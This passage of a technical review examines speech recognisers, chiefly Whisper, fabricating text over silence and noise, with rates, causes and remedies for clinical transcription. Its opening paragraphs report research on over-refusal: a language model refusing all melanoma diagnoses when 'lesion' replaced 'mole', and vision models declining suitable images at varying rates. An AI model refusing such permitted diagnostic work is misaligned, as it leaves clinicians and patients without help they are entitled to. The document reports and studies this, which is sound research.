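The prior better explains what a model writes than whether it writes at all. In Vohra's clearest example, Claude went from 94 melanoma diagnoses to 100 refusals when the prompt for the 65-year-old white man said "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole". No sensible expectation about skin disease changes that much between the two words. The same substitution hardly affected GPT-5.4, which gave its most common diagnosis 62% of the time for a mole and 65% for a lesion in the patient group where Vohra tried it. Claude seems to have learned to refuse in this situation, and the word "mole", combined with the description, somehow prevented the refusal. The Bayesian account doesn't cover that learned tendency to refuse. Asadi and colleagues saw something similar when they compared different interfaces to the same models. The public chat interfaces reported a missing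 image more often than the developer interfaces did, until the prompt mentioned an attachment.

A model's size and age do not consistently predict how often it answers on unsuitable images either. Ahmed and colleagues found that within one family of open models, this rate fell from 45% to 28% as the models grew from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. But Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a commercial model could have a higher rate than its predecessor. Chance also affects how a model behaves. Ahmed and colleagues trained the same model to decline in four separate runs, each with a different random starting point, and the share of suitable images it refused to discuss ranged from 3.5% to 25%.

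Speech recognisers from the same family also behave differently. OpenAI's Whisper turbo differs from Whisper large-v3 mainly in having a much smaller decoder, with four layers instead of 32. Zolkepli tested both on clips in which a word or phrase repeats a known number of times. At the 95th percentile, large-v3 output the correct number of repeats and turbo output 18 times too many, although a smaller decoder might be expected to be a weaker language model and so less prone to run on by itself. Turbo looped on only 17% of the recordings where large-v3 had looped. Both versions are prone to repetition, but mostly on different recordings, so a hospital cannot assume that testing one will reveal the other's failures.

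## What speech recognisers write over silence and noise

Published fabrication rates for Whisper range from about 1% to 100% of recordings. The studies report largely similar model behaviour, but they used very different audio and different definitions of fabrication.

### Interviews with long pauses

The best-known figure for invented text, about 1%, comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a collection of research interviews in which people talk about their lives, retell fairy tales and describe pictures. Some of the speakers have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes it harder to speak, and the others are a control group. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of English audio from 437 people into 13,140 segments of roughly one sentence, averaging ten seconds, and sent them to OpenAI's Whisper service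 in April and May 2023.

To find fabrications, the researchers ran each segment through Whisper twice, because invented text often changes between runs while correctly transcribed words should stay the same. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper got this roughly right both times, then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter" in the first run and an instruction about dipping sticks in egg wash in the second. A program picked out segments where the two transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more text than the human transcript. The researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed fabrications in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total.

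This is probably an undercount, as Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge, because the filter misses any fabrication that comes out the same in both runs. The undercount may be larger than it sounds, because the phrases Whisper most often writes over silence are short and fixed, and comparing two runs is a poor way to catch this most common kind of fabrication.

The two runs produced 312 transcripts with fabrications, and the researchers judged 38% of them harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotyping appeared in 19%; invented names, relationships or health conditions in 13%; and false authority, such as a made-up web address, in 8%. These categories are broad enough to include "Thank you for watching", which misrepresents who is speaking but would do little damage in a medical record. Invented health information is more worrying there. Fortune (2024), which also covered hospitals' use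 of Whisper, gives the example of a non-existent drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

Whisper fabricated text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. The gap remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, education and other characteristics (1.8% against 1.1%). They suspected that pauses caused it. A voice activity detector found no speech in 41% of the average segment from speakers with aphasia, compared with 15% for controls.

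Within each group, however, pauses hardly separate the failures from the rest. Among speakers with aphasia, segments with fabrications were 42.4% non-vocal and the others 40.6%. Among controls, the figures were 16.2% and 15.4%. Koenecke and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a fabrication when the others stay the same. Its coefficient for the non-vocal share is 0.951, so going from the control group's average to the aphasia group's multiplies the odds by

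$$e^{0.951 \times (0.41 - 0.15)} \approx 1.28$$

In the same model, ten extra spoken words multiply the odds of fabrication by about 1.75. Pauses inside a sentence-long segment therefore seem to contribute to fabrication, but they explain only a modest part of it.

The 1.4% figure is also out of date. When the researchers ran the 187 segments through Whisper again in December 2023, only 12 still produced fabrications. They attribute the drop to an update the month before. Chance cannot explain so large a drop, because the counts imply that 125 of the segments had produced fabrications in both earlier runs. In a random sample of 250 segments from the full set, one produced a fabrication that had not appeared in either earlier run.

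### Recordings with no speech

Before compiling HALAS, the same group in Kraków studied the simpler case of audio without speech. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of everyday sounds, artificial noise and pure silence. They had removed everything tagged as speech, singing or music, so any words in the output had to be fabricated. Whisper produced letters or numbers for 40.3% of the files. In a subset of ten-second clips, the rate varied moderately with the type of sound, from 31% for environmental and background sounds to 49% for sounds with no clear source.

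"Thank you" made up 25% of the fabricated outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10%. The ten most common outputs accounted for more than half. But about 40,000 outputs each appeared only once. Together these made up a third of the total, and a blocklist of known phrases would not catch them.

Other languages have their own stock phrases. Healy's *The Sound of Silence* collects users' reports that Whisper fills silence with a translator's credit in Arabic, a subtitle credit for the broadcaster ZDF in German, and a reminder to like and subscribe in Romanian. This fits the explanation that Whisper learned these phrases from captions running over the silent ends of videos, since a quirk in how the model handles sound would not obviously produce a different sign-off in each language.

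The length of a recording matters too. Barański and colleagues took 200 of the files and cut or extended them to fixed lengths.

| Length of non-speech audio | Share of files that produced text |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% |

When a file produced text at a new length, the text was the same as before in less than a third of cases, so the sound alone does not determine the phrase. It is unclear why the rate dips at ten seconds. Whisper pads short inputs to fill its 30-second window, so a one-second clip is mostly padding, but that does not explain why 30 seconds of continuous noise also produces text so often. The 11.6% should not be taken as typical of ten-second clips, because the group found rates of 31% to 49% in a larger test.

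Zolkepli found much higher rates with a benchmark that includes three sets of clips without speech. The table gives the share of these clips for which each OpenAI model produced words.

| Audio | Clips | large-v2 | large-v3 | turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone | 42 | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Music | 600 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Other non-speech sounds | 1,168 | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% |

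If punctuation counts as output, every figure in the table becomes 100%. All three models wrote at least a full stop for every clip.

Room tone is the faint background sound of a quiet room, so it is the closest of the three to a silent consultation. It is also the smallest set, with 42 clips (six noise levels at seven lengths). The 61.9% for large-v3 is 26 of those clips, and turbo did better by one clip. The music figures may be slightly too high because Zolkepli could not rule out singing in some tracks.

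He also tested the models on 4,421 real recordings in which a voice activity detector had found no speech, and all three produced words for nearly all of them. The result for large-v3 is largely circular, because he had collected the recordings by running large-v3 and keeping the ones it failed on. The failures of large-v2 and turbo are stronger evidence, although recordings that one version of Whisper gets wrong are likely to be hard for the others.

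### Silence before and after speech

Recordings of consultations usually contain speech as well as silence. Barański and colleagues tested Whisper on a similar mix by taking 80 recordings of about ten seconds that it had transcribed correctly and adding non-speech sounds before the speech, after it, or both. They counted a transcript as a failure if it contained repeated text or a phrase from their list of typical fabrications. Whisper failed on 0.3% of files with one second of added sound, 11.9% with ten seconds, 27.8% with 20 seconds and 44.5% with 30 seconds. The true rates are probably higher, because the list does not include one-off inventions.

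Much of the increase came once files exceeded 30 seconds, because Whisper then has to process a second window, which may contain no speech. The software can also supply the earlier transcript as context. Adding pure silence was about as harmful as adding sound, with failures in 17.1% of files compared with 21.1%. Two-thirds of the failures with silence involved a stock phrase, while four-fifths of those with other sounds involved repetition.

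Choosing one token at a time doesn't seem to be the main cause of Whisper's failures in these tests, at least for speech surrounded by noise. Whisper could miss a more probable empty transcript this way, and beam search reduces that risk by keeping several candidate transcripts open. But going from one candidate to five raised the failure rate from 19.5% to 28.2%. The share of files with repetition stayed at about 15%, while the share with a stock phrase tripled from about 5% to 15%.

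Repetition can be extreme. In Zolkepli's test with words repeated a known number of times, a version of turbo adapted for Malay output 73 times too many repeats at the 95th percentile. A few such transcripts can distort an average. The same model's word error rate on ordinary Malaysian speech fell from 60.7% to 33.9% when he left out the roughly 1% of clips whose transcripts contained a long run of one repeated token. Loops like this would at least be obvious to anyone reading the transcript.

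### Why the rates range from 1% to 100%

The choice of audio makes the largest difference. Zolkepli compared large-v3's failures on GigaSpeech, AudioSet and five other collections, counting only the obvious ones.

| Collection | Type of audio | Clips with an obvious failure |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube, heavy background noise | 54.70% |
| AMI | Meetings, distant microphones | 2.94% |
| GigaSpeech | Podcasts and YouTube, cut to speech | 0.41% |
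| Earnings-22 | Conference calls | 0.39% |
| People's Speech, "dirty" part | Clean audio, unreliable transcripts | 0.11% |
| VoxPopuli | Parliamentary speeches | 0.05% |
| People's Speech, "clean" part | Carefully selected read speech | 0.01% |

The highest rate is more than 5,000 times the lowest, even though the model and the counting rule were the same throughout. Part of the difference comes from trimming recordings down to speech. Koenecke and colleagues also trimmed their recordings around sentences, which kept the pauses within sentences but presumably removed many of the longer gaps between them.

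Decoding settings probably explain much of the gap between the 40.3% that Barański and colleagues found and Zolkepli's 89.9%. Both figures are for large-v3 on everyday sounds and exclude transcripts that contain only punctuation. Barański and colleagues kept most of Whisper's default settings, which include rules for discarding segments that seem silent. Zolkepli used plain decoding and turned off the feature that tries again when a transcript looks faulty. But he also let the model guess the language, while Barański and colleagues set it to English, and the two sets of sounds only partly overlap, so the effect of the settings alone is unknown. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, does not offer these safeguards, so two products built on the same model could fabricate text at very different rates.

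Counting punctuation raises the rate for large-v3 on room tone from 62% to 100%. Zolkepli writes that this choice can change published rates by more than a factor of ten, but in his own table it always changes them by less than a factor of two. A stray full stop does no harm in a clinical note, so the rates that count only words are more useful.

A narrow definition of fabrication can also lower the reported rate. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) gives rates between 0.003% and 1.8% for eight recognisers built around language models, tested on recordings of speech. It counts a transcript as hallucinated only if it is more than 50% longer than the correct one and has no words in common with it. The transcript with the invented mixing bowl would not count, nor would any other that adds an invented sentence to the end of an accurate one, because it would still contain words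 the speaker said.

### Recognisers other than Whisper

Koenecke and colleagues selected 187 segments because Whisper had failed on them, then ran them through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. They found no comparable fabrications and concluded that fabrication was specific to OpenAI. The comparison shows that the other services did not share Whisper's failures, but it provides very little evidence about whether they had failures of their own on other recordings.

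Later work shows that some other recognisers also fabricate text. In HALAS, Barański and colleagues tested three NVIDIA models and four versions of Whisper on difficult excerpts from earnings calls. The NVIDIA models fabricated text in 30% to 34% of excerpts, and the Whisper versions did so in 21% to 44%. These rates do not represent ordinary use, because the researchers chose excerpts on which the models disagreed. All the excerpts contained speech, so the results do not cover silence.

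Thirteen words and phrases appeared in the lists of fabrications for all seven models, including "thank you", "okay" and "yeah". For Parakeet, one of the NVIDIA models, the ten most common fabrications made up 83% of the total. The shared list also includes "ahead" and "question", which sound like an operator inviting the next caller to speak. If the surrounding conversation influences what a model invents, fabrications in a consultation may sound medical, which would make them harder to notice than a sign-off from a video.

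*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* includes a test on Primock57, a set of mock consultations with general practitioners. Whisper large-v3 had the lowest fabrication rate of the models tested, at 4.5%. The rate was 13.7% for a version of wav2vec2, 22.8% for Qwen2-Audio and 27.4% for the larger SeamlessM4T model. A language model made the judgements about fabrication. It agreed with human annotators 60% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 71% of the time.

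That study defines hallucination broadly enough to include some mishearing. In one of its medical examples, the speaker says "probably i i had asthma" and SeamlessM4T outputs "What about Erasmus?" The judge and the human annotators called this a hallucination, but "Erasmus" sounds a little like "asthma", and the annotators of HALAS might have classified at least that word as a phonetic error. The figure for wav2vec2 probably includes many garbled words, since that model has no decoder that generates each word from the text so far. The ranking still suggests that switching away from Whisper would not by itself solve the problem.

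#### Newer transcription and audio models

OpenAI's more recent transcription models seem to fabricate less. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) describes an internal OpenAI test with background noise and gaps in speech. The December 2025 version of gpt-4o-mini-transcribe produced about 90% fewer fabrications than "Whisper v2" and about 70% fewer than earlier GPT-4o transcription models. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates, so the improvement is hard to interpret. A 90% reduction would leave a rate of about 9% if the starting rate was the 86% that Zolkepli measured for large-v2 on room tone, but 0.1% if it was 1%.

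*Transcription model gpt-4o-mini-transcribe prompt leakage*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes what may be a new type of failure in a newer model. During long pauses and background noise, the model writes out the last sentence of its own prompt. Developers use such prompts to help with unusual words. If a medical product's prompt contained a list of drug names, the same fault could add a drug to the transcript that nobody had mentioned. This is one user's report, and it does not establish how common the problem is or whether later versions still have it.

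General-purpose models that accept audio can be very sensitive to how a question about it is worded. In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) played models recordings of noise and asked, "What does the speaker say in the recording?" GPT-4o-Audio answered correctly 6.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.1%. The question implies that somebody is speaking, but the open model Llama-Omni2 still scored 99.9%.

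*MECAT* (2025) asked models to describe the speech in two clips that contained none. Gemini 2.5 Flash found no speech in either, but other models did worse. For example, the larger of two Qwen2.5-Omni models reported hearing "I'm going to go ahead and do that" in one clip and "you" in the other. Two clips are far too few to estimate a rate, but Gemini's correct answers here suggest that its poor score in HalluAudio had a lot to do with the wording of the question.

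### Which figures apply to a consultation

The figures of 90% to 100% apply only to stretches of audio with no speech, and only if the product passes them to the recogniser without the usual safeguards. They don't measure how many sentences in a conversation will be wrong. The 0.01% for carefully selected read speech is equally misleading because it is too low for a consultation, where people aren't reading continuously from a script into a good microphone.

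The AphasiaBank rate is more relevant because the recordings are of two people talking, with natural pauses. The rate is per segment, so at 1.4%, a 15-minute consultation cut into 90 ten-second segments would have about 1.3 segments with fabricated text. The updated service would presumably do better. The AMI recordings may be the closest acoustic match, because they are of unscripted conversation picked up by distant microphones, but their 2.94% rate counts only the most obvious failures.

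The tests with added silence are a better guide to what happens when a doctor stops talking to examine a patient or type. In those tests, failures became much more common as the silence grew from one second to 30. A product that removes silence before transcribing should avoid many of these failures, provided it recognises breathing, keyboard noise and rustling paper as non-speech.

The effect of noise underneath speech depends on the kind of noise. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added noise to 272 simulated consultations and transcribed them with Whisper large-v3. In the original recordings, the model inserted 2.99 extra words for every 100 spoken. Steady noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic reduced this to between 2.3 and 2.5. Background voices raised it to 4.7 when quiet and 14.6 when loud. Some of those extra words may be accurate transcriptions of the background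 voices, but they would be just as wrong in the patient's record. In one example, a patient describes an ache in the ankle, and the transcript of the noisy recording adds a question about blood in the stool and the statement "I take Metformin".

Steady noise can cause clinical errors even when the insertion rate is low. At the loudest level, the share of consultations with an error about whether a symptom or other clinical detail was present rose from 19% to 40%. Dropping the "don't" from "I don't see that larger circular rash" is one such error, and the insertion rate does not count it because it adds no words.

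None of these studies tested the silent parts of real consultations, where even a short fabrication could matter. "Thanks for watching" is easy to recognise as an error, and an extra "thank you" is usually harmless. But all seven models in HALAS fabricated "yeah", and six fabricated "yes". If a doctor asks about chest pain and the patient silently shakes their head, a recogniser that writes "yeah" into the pause records the opposite of the patient's answer, and the error looks like a normal reply.

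## Suppressing invented text without deleting real speech

A recogniser may output no text for an empty room because it detects that nobody spoke, or because training has made it less likely to output text at all. The phrase "thank you" is a good way to test which, because it made up a quarter of the text that Barański and colleagues obtained from Whisper over non-speech audio, but patients also say it. A good remedy removes the phrase when the recogniser invents it and keeps it when someone says it.

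Bayes' rule shows why the difference is easy to miss. For a recording $x$, the odds that nobody spoke are

$$\frac{P(\text{no speech} \mid x)}{P(\text{speech} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{no speech})}{P(\text{speech})} \times \frac{P(x \mid \text{no speech})}{P(x \mid \text{speech})}$$

Detection affects the last fraction, which depends on the recording, while reluctance affects the prior odds, which are the same for every recording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that retraining gives a model prior odds of 9 to 1 in favour of no text. A clear "thank you" is 1,000 times as probable if somebody spoke, so the odds fall to 9 to 1,000 and the model writes it. A murmured "thank you" is only three times as probable if somebody spoke, so the odds are still 9 to 3 in favour of no text and the model drops it. A model with even prior odds would write both. Either model could pass a test that uses only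 silence and clear speech.

### Removing silence before transcription

The most common remedy is a voice activity detector (VAD), which estimates the probability that each short window of audio contains speech. Software keeps the windows that score above a threshold, usually with a small margin around them, and discards the rest before the recogniser runs.

Barański and colleagues compared two VADs with other remedies on recordings of speech with everyday sounds added before or after it. As before, a failure is a loop or a phrase from their list.

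| Remedy | Transcripts with a failure | Word error rate (WER) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| WebRTC VAD | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Whisper setting that skips silences over 20 seconds | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| Silero VAD | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Filter for loops and listed phrases | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero VAD plus the filter | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The filter scores zero by construction, because it deletes exactly what the test counts. The word error rate (WER) is more informative. It is lower with Silero than with the filter, and lowest with both together. However, the speech came from recordings that Whisper had already transcribed correctly, so it was probably easy to detect.

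Whispered speech is harder to preserve. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) ran Whisper large-v3 with Silero in two ways. In one, Silero only set the segment boundaries, and Whisper received all the audio. In the other, Silero also discarded whatever it classified as silence. Discarding audio reduced the number of silent or noisy clips that produced text from six out of ten to none, though the invented text it prevented was only a stray full stop or "so". It also raised the WER on whispered dictation from 10.1% to 51.4%, mostly through missing words.

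The WER on ordinary speech in a quiet room barely changed, from 8.3% to 8.0%, so a developer who tested only ordinary speech would not have noticed a problem. The whispered dictation consisted of only 16 clips from one speaker, but the researchers found a similar effect in public recordings of 107 people whispering a passage. The average WER rose from 11.5% to 38.3%, and the number of speakers with a WER of at least 20% rose from 20 to 62.

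Lowering Silero's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 still left a WER of 41.1% on the whispered dictation. With another detector, TEN VAD, the WER was 10.7%, and two of the ten clips without speech produced text. TEN classified 79% of the whispered audio as speech, compared with 37% for Silero. It was also more likely to classify background chatter as speech, which could be a problem in a busy clinic. Mansoor and colleagues did not test what Whisper writes when TEN lets chatter through. They work for a dictation company that is developing its own recogniser, but they have released their recordings and code.

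Patients with speech disorders face a similar risk. In *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset*, Jiang, Tobin and colleagues (2024) describe a test in Project Euphonia, Google's collection of disordered speech. A VAD marked about 8,000 of 825,000 recordings as containing no speech. Speech-language pathologists listened to 596 of these and found speech in 47.7%. The error rate was highest for people whose larynx had been removed and people with vocal cord paralysis, multiple sclerosis or Down syndrome.

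The 47.7% is a share of the rejected recordings. If it holds for all 8,000, the VAD wrongly rejected only about 0.5% of the collection. But some speakers lose a much larger share of their recordings. For 20 people with the most affected conditions, the same VAD would have rejected about 4,000 of 32,000 recordings, or one in eight, while another VAD would have rejected about 500. Some of those recordings may have been empty, but that would not explain why one VAD would reject eight times as many as the other on the same audio.

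One solution is to train a speech detector for the individual. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a Czech teenager who breathes through an opening in the windpipe and has severely slurred speech. A standard detector could not reliably distinguish the teenager's weak voice from other sounds. The team trained a simple classifier on 1,057 one-second samples of this speaker's speech and silence, and allowed pauses of up to two seconds within an utterance. In validation tests, this largely closed the gap in accuracy between automatic and manual segmentation. Allowing longer pauses helps with halting speech because a detector that ends the segment after half a second of silence must detect the voice again each time the speaker resumes. A clinic could hardly train a detector for every patient,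 but it could choose a more permissive one.

### Whisper's built-in thresholds

Whisper also has a built-in rule that discards a segment if the probability of its no-speech marker is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the output tokens is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%. A third threshold flags text with a compression ratio above 2.4 as a possible loop, because repetitive text shrinks a lot when compressed. Cloudflare, which hosts a version of Whisper, lists these values as defaults and lets developers change them.

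The first rule removes text only when both conditions are met, so a confident fabrication stays in the transcript however high the no-speech probability is. In the earlier invented example, the three tokens of "Thanks for watching" had probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Their average log-probability is −0.46, well above the cutoff, so Whisper would keep the phrase. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, report that fabrications often have both high confidence and a low no-speech probability, so they meet neither condition for removal. Real speech, such as a patient's mumbled "thank you", could easily meet both conditions and be deleted.

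Lowering the no-speech threshold helps some versions of Whisper more than others. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* includes a test that rejected output based only on the no-speech probability. For Whisper medium, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 cut the average fabrication rate on three sets of non-speech clips from 29.5% to 13.1%, but the share of clear audiobook clips rejected rose from 0.14% to 0.80%. For large-v3, a smaller change, from 0.6 to 0.5, only cut the fabrication rate from about 47% to 46%.

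Zolkepli points out that products running Whisper through the serving program vLLM lack these built-in rules. According to vLLM's *Speech to Text APIs*, the detailed output format has fields for average log-probability and compression ratio but does not support the no-speech probability. A developer could therefore use that output to rebuild the repetition check, but not the rule for silence.

### Lists of known phrases

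Because Whisper often invents the same phrases, software can search for them in a finished transcript. Barański and colleagues built a list of these phrases, which they call a bag of hallucinations, from outputs that Whisper produced more than four times from non-speech audio. They then used a separate language model to remove phrases common in English, keeping only phrases with a log-probability below −10.

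The list includes "thanks for watching", which scored −13.3, but not "thank you", which scored −9.2, because deleting every "thank you" would remove many real ones. The filter therefore keeps a patient's real "thank you" but also leaves the most common fabrication in place. The list omits "so", "okay" and "oh" for the same reason. A list works best for phrases that would be absurd in the setting, and the researchers suggest that software transcribing a physician could safely delete any "subtitles by" credit.

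One proposed way to reduce mistakes is to check each match against the recording. A second model tries to line up the phrase's speech sounds with the audio, and a poor fit or an implausible duration suggests that nobody said it. In principle, the software could then judge each "thank you" separately, although this requires more computing and would presumably work less well on slurred speech.

Zolkepli found that a much longer list, with 40,891 phrases in 100 languages, is useful mainly after another method has shown that the audio contains no speech. On real recordings in which a VAD found no voice, 54% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a listed phrase, but so did roughly a fifth of its outputs on clips with speech from the same collections. Some of the matches on speech clips may also have been fabrications, but deleting them all would probably remove many genuine short replies.

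### Changing the model's internal activity

Other remedies alter the recogniser itself. Wang and colleagues looked for the attention heads in Whisper's decoder that contribute most to fabrication. Each decoder layer has 20 heads, which determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. Switching off three heads in every layer cut the fabrication rate on UrbanSound8K, a set of short city noises, from 99.97% to 24.10%, but raised the WER on clear audiobook speech from 2.12% to 3.57%.

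To reduce this side effect, the team switched the three heads back on and trained only them, using 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts. The resulting model, Calm-Whisper, fabricated text on 15.51% of the clips, with a WER of 2.19%. Fabrications longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. When the team trained the whole decoder on the same material, the fabrication rate fell to 0.01%, but the WER rose to 100%, the same as for a model that outputs no text.

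Training only three heads avoided that outcome for audiobooks, but the method does nothing to preserve a faint "thank you". Every training example had an empty transcript, so the model could reduce its loss by becoming less likely to output text, even for speech. The team tested speech recognition only on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, where such a model may do nearly as well as one that detects silence.

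Aparin and colleagues leave Whisper's weights alone and adjust the encoder's activity while it runs. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses this activity as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at once. For large-v3 there are 10,240 features, with 50 active at a time. The researchers trained a classifier to predict which non-speech clips would lead to fabrications, then picked the ten features with the most influence on its predictions. During transcription they shift those features away from fabrication:

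$$z' = z + \alpha\,(s \odot \bar{z})$$

Here $z$ is the list of feature values, $\bar{z}$ holds their typical sizes, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The entries of $s$ are +1 or −1 for the ten chosen features and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.

Steering two layers cut the fabrication rate across about 27,000 non-speech clips from 86.88% to 27.33%. The WER on the clearer audiobook recordings rose from 2.11% to 3.70%. On a collection of Mandarin speech, the character error rate rose from 10.54% to 66.24%, which would make the recogniser useless for Mandarin-speaking patients. Aparin and colleagues think the error rate rose partly because the autoencoder's training data contained no Chinese speech. Steering only the last layer seems a better trade-off for English, with a fabrication rate of 29.03% and a WER of 2.38%.

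Projection works in the decoder instead. The projection study compares the decoder's activity on non-speech clips that produced text with its activity on non-speech clips that correctly produced none. It finds the few directions $B$ in which the two groups differ most, then removes those directions from the activity $h$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(hB^\top)B$$

This raises the model's no-speech probability, so the usual threshold rejects more segments. In the gated version, Whisper first runs normally, and the software applies the projection only if the no-speech probability is at least 5%.

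The following figures are for large-v3, with audiobook WER from the clearer part of LibriSpeech.

| Method | Fabrication rate on UrbanSound8K | Audiobook WER |
|---|---|---|
| Calm-Whisper | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
| Autoencoder steering, two layers | 95.98% → 19.88% | 2.11% → 3.70% |
| Gated projection | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% |

Ranking the methods by their final fabrication rates would be unfair because the studies count fabrications differently. Wang and colleagues count any text at all, while the other two studies count only text that gets past a form of Whisper's no-speech filter. As a result, the starting rates differ even though the model and the clips are the same.

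In the projection study, gated projection rejected 2.86% of the clearer audiobook clips outright, and applying the projection to every clip raised this to 10.50%. A conventional VAD rejected none of them and had a WER of 2.67%. Its average fabrication rate across three sets of noises was 5.24%, only slightly above the 4.09% for gated projection, so the VAD looks like the better choice for clear speech. The comparison does not cover whispers or disordered speech. The VAD would probably do worse on these, but gated projection already rejects some clear speech and may well do worse on them too.

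### Retraining with silence and speech

If training on silence alone makes a model omit real speech, the training may also need examples in which someone actually speaks the phrases the model tends to invent. Zolkepli tested this idea after examining the Malay version of Whisper turbo, which the company Mesolitica had trained partly on non-speech audio. The Malay version produced text for 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 80.7% for the original turbo. But when a synthetic voice spoke phrases that Whisper tends to invent, it recovered 41.1% of them, compared with 68.0% for the original. It also output nothing for 58.0% of clips in which a voice repeated a word or phrase.

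Zolkepli concludes that the model learned a prior against writing and did not learn to detect silence. The deleted repetitions support this, but the 41.1% phrase recovery rate is weaker evidence, because the test phrases covered 83 languages and adapting the model to Malay had badly damaged its other languages. An older Malay version of Whisper wrote words on far more of the non-speech sounds (76.0%), yet recovered only 31.3% of the phrases. Much of the loss may therefore come from the damage to other languages.

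His own experiments are a better test. He retrained large-v3 in 33 ways, varying how much of the model could change, which parts, and how fast. He ran each configuration twice. One training set had 36,183 clips, and the correct transcript for 77% of them was empty. The other added 22,845 clips of synthetic voices speaking the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, each labelled with what the voice said. This reduced the share of empty transcripts to 47%.

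Retraining without the spoken phrases mostly failed. In 28 of the 33 runs, the model still wrote words for more than 90% of the real recordings in which a VAD had found no voice. No run recovered more than 60.2% of the spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% before retraining. Adding the spoken phrases reduced fabrication in 31 of the 33 pairs and raised recovery in 32. Fabrication fell by a median of 11.8 percentage points, and recovery rose by a median of 18.6 points.

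The two pairs in which fabrication rose are the most informative, because only they include runs that became very quiet without the spoken phrases.

| Version of large-v3 | Words on voice-free recordings | Spoken phrases recovered | Audiobook WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| Pair A, without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% |
| Pair A, with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% |
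| Pair B, without spoken phrases | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% |
| Pair B, with spoken phrases | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% |

Zolkepli considers the pair A model trained with spoken phrases the best overall. Its fabrication rate on room tone fell from 61.9% to 2.4% (one clip out of 42), but it still wrote words 47.8% of the time on the real voice-free recordings. Those recordings are unusually hard because Zolkepli selected them for making large-v3 fail, but they include background noise that a clinic microphone might pick up. The model's audiobook WER is also just above 4.0%, the upper limit of the only range he says anyone would ship. If a WER of 4.7% is acceptable, pair B's model halves the remaining fabrication and recovers nearly as many phrases.

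These results support training on both silence and speech, but they don't establish that the choice of phrases matters. About 92% of the added clips are in languages other than English, so the benefit may come from hearing far more multilingual speech. A third training set, with the same number of ordinary phrases in the same languages, would test this. All the retrained models were also less accurate than the original on a broader test of 58 languages, although adding the spoken phrases usually made the drop smaller.

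The silence examples may also contain faint speech. Zolkepli found many of his real recordings by looking for words where Silero detected no speech, and used some of them in training with an empty transcript. Mansoor and colleagues found that Silero misses much whispered speech. If any of the training recordings contained a faint voice, they trained the model to ignore it. In the test, a correctly transcribed whisper would likewise count as a fabrication.

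The effect of retraining also seems to depend on which parts of the model can change. With the spoken phrases included, models that could adjust only their attention components still wrote words on 76% to 91% of the voice-free recordings. Allowing changes to the feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately, reduced fabrication in all 15 matched comparisons. This is hard to reconcile with Calm-Whisper, which improved greatly through changes to attention heads alone. The two studies differ too much in their recordings and amount of training to say why their results disagree.

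### Testing for both kinds of error

A fair test has to measure how often a system invents text during silence and how often it deletes real speech, using the same settings for both. Otherwise a developer could report the fabrication rate with an aggressive filter and the accuracy with a lenient one. The test should also run the complete product, as Mansoor and colleagues recommend, because the VAD or the serving software can matter more than the model.

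The test should include the speech that a filter is most likely to delete, such as whispers, weak or slurred voices, speech with long pauses, and one-word replies. It should also include people actually saying the phrases that the recogniser tends to invent, with room noise around them. Zolkepli added two seconds of room tone to each side of his spoken phrases. The quiet Malay model's recovery then fell from 41.1% to 35.4%, while large-v3's fell by only about one point, a difference that a test on bare clips would mostly have missed.

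Even a low deletion rate can outweigh a large drop in fabrications, because a consultation contains much more speech than silence. In a consultation with 20 silent stretches and 200 short replies, a filter that cuts the fabrication rate over silence from 30% to 2% would prevent an average of 5.6 invented passages. If it also deleted 3% of the replies, the transcript would lose six real answers, possibly including a "yes" to a question about allergies.

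Evaluations should report results for individual speakers or groups as well as averages, because a filter that works for most patients may remove nearly everything a few others say. These could include people with aphasia, whose long pauses give a voice activity detector (VAD) more chances to cut their speech.

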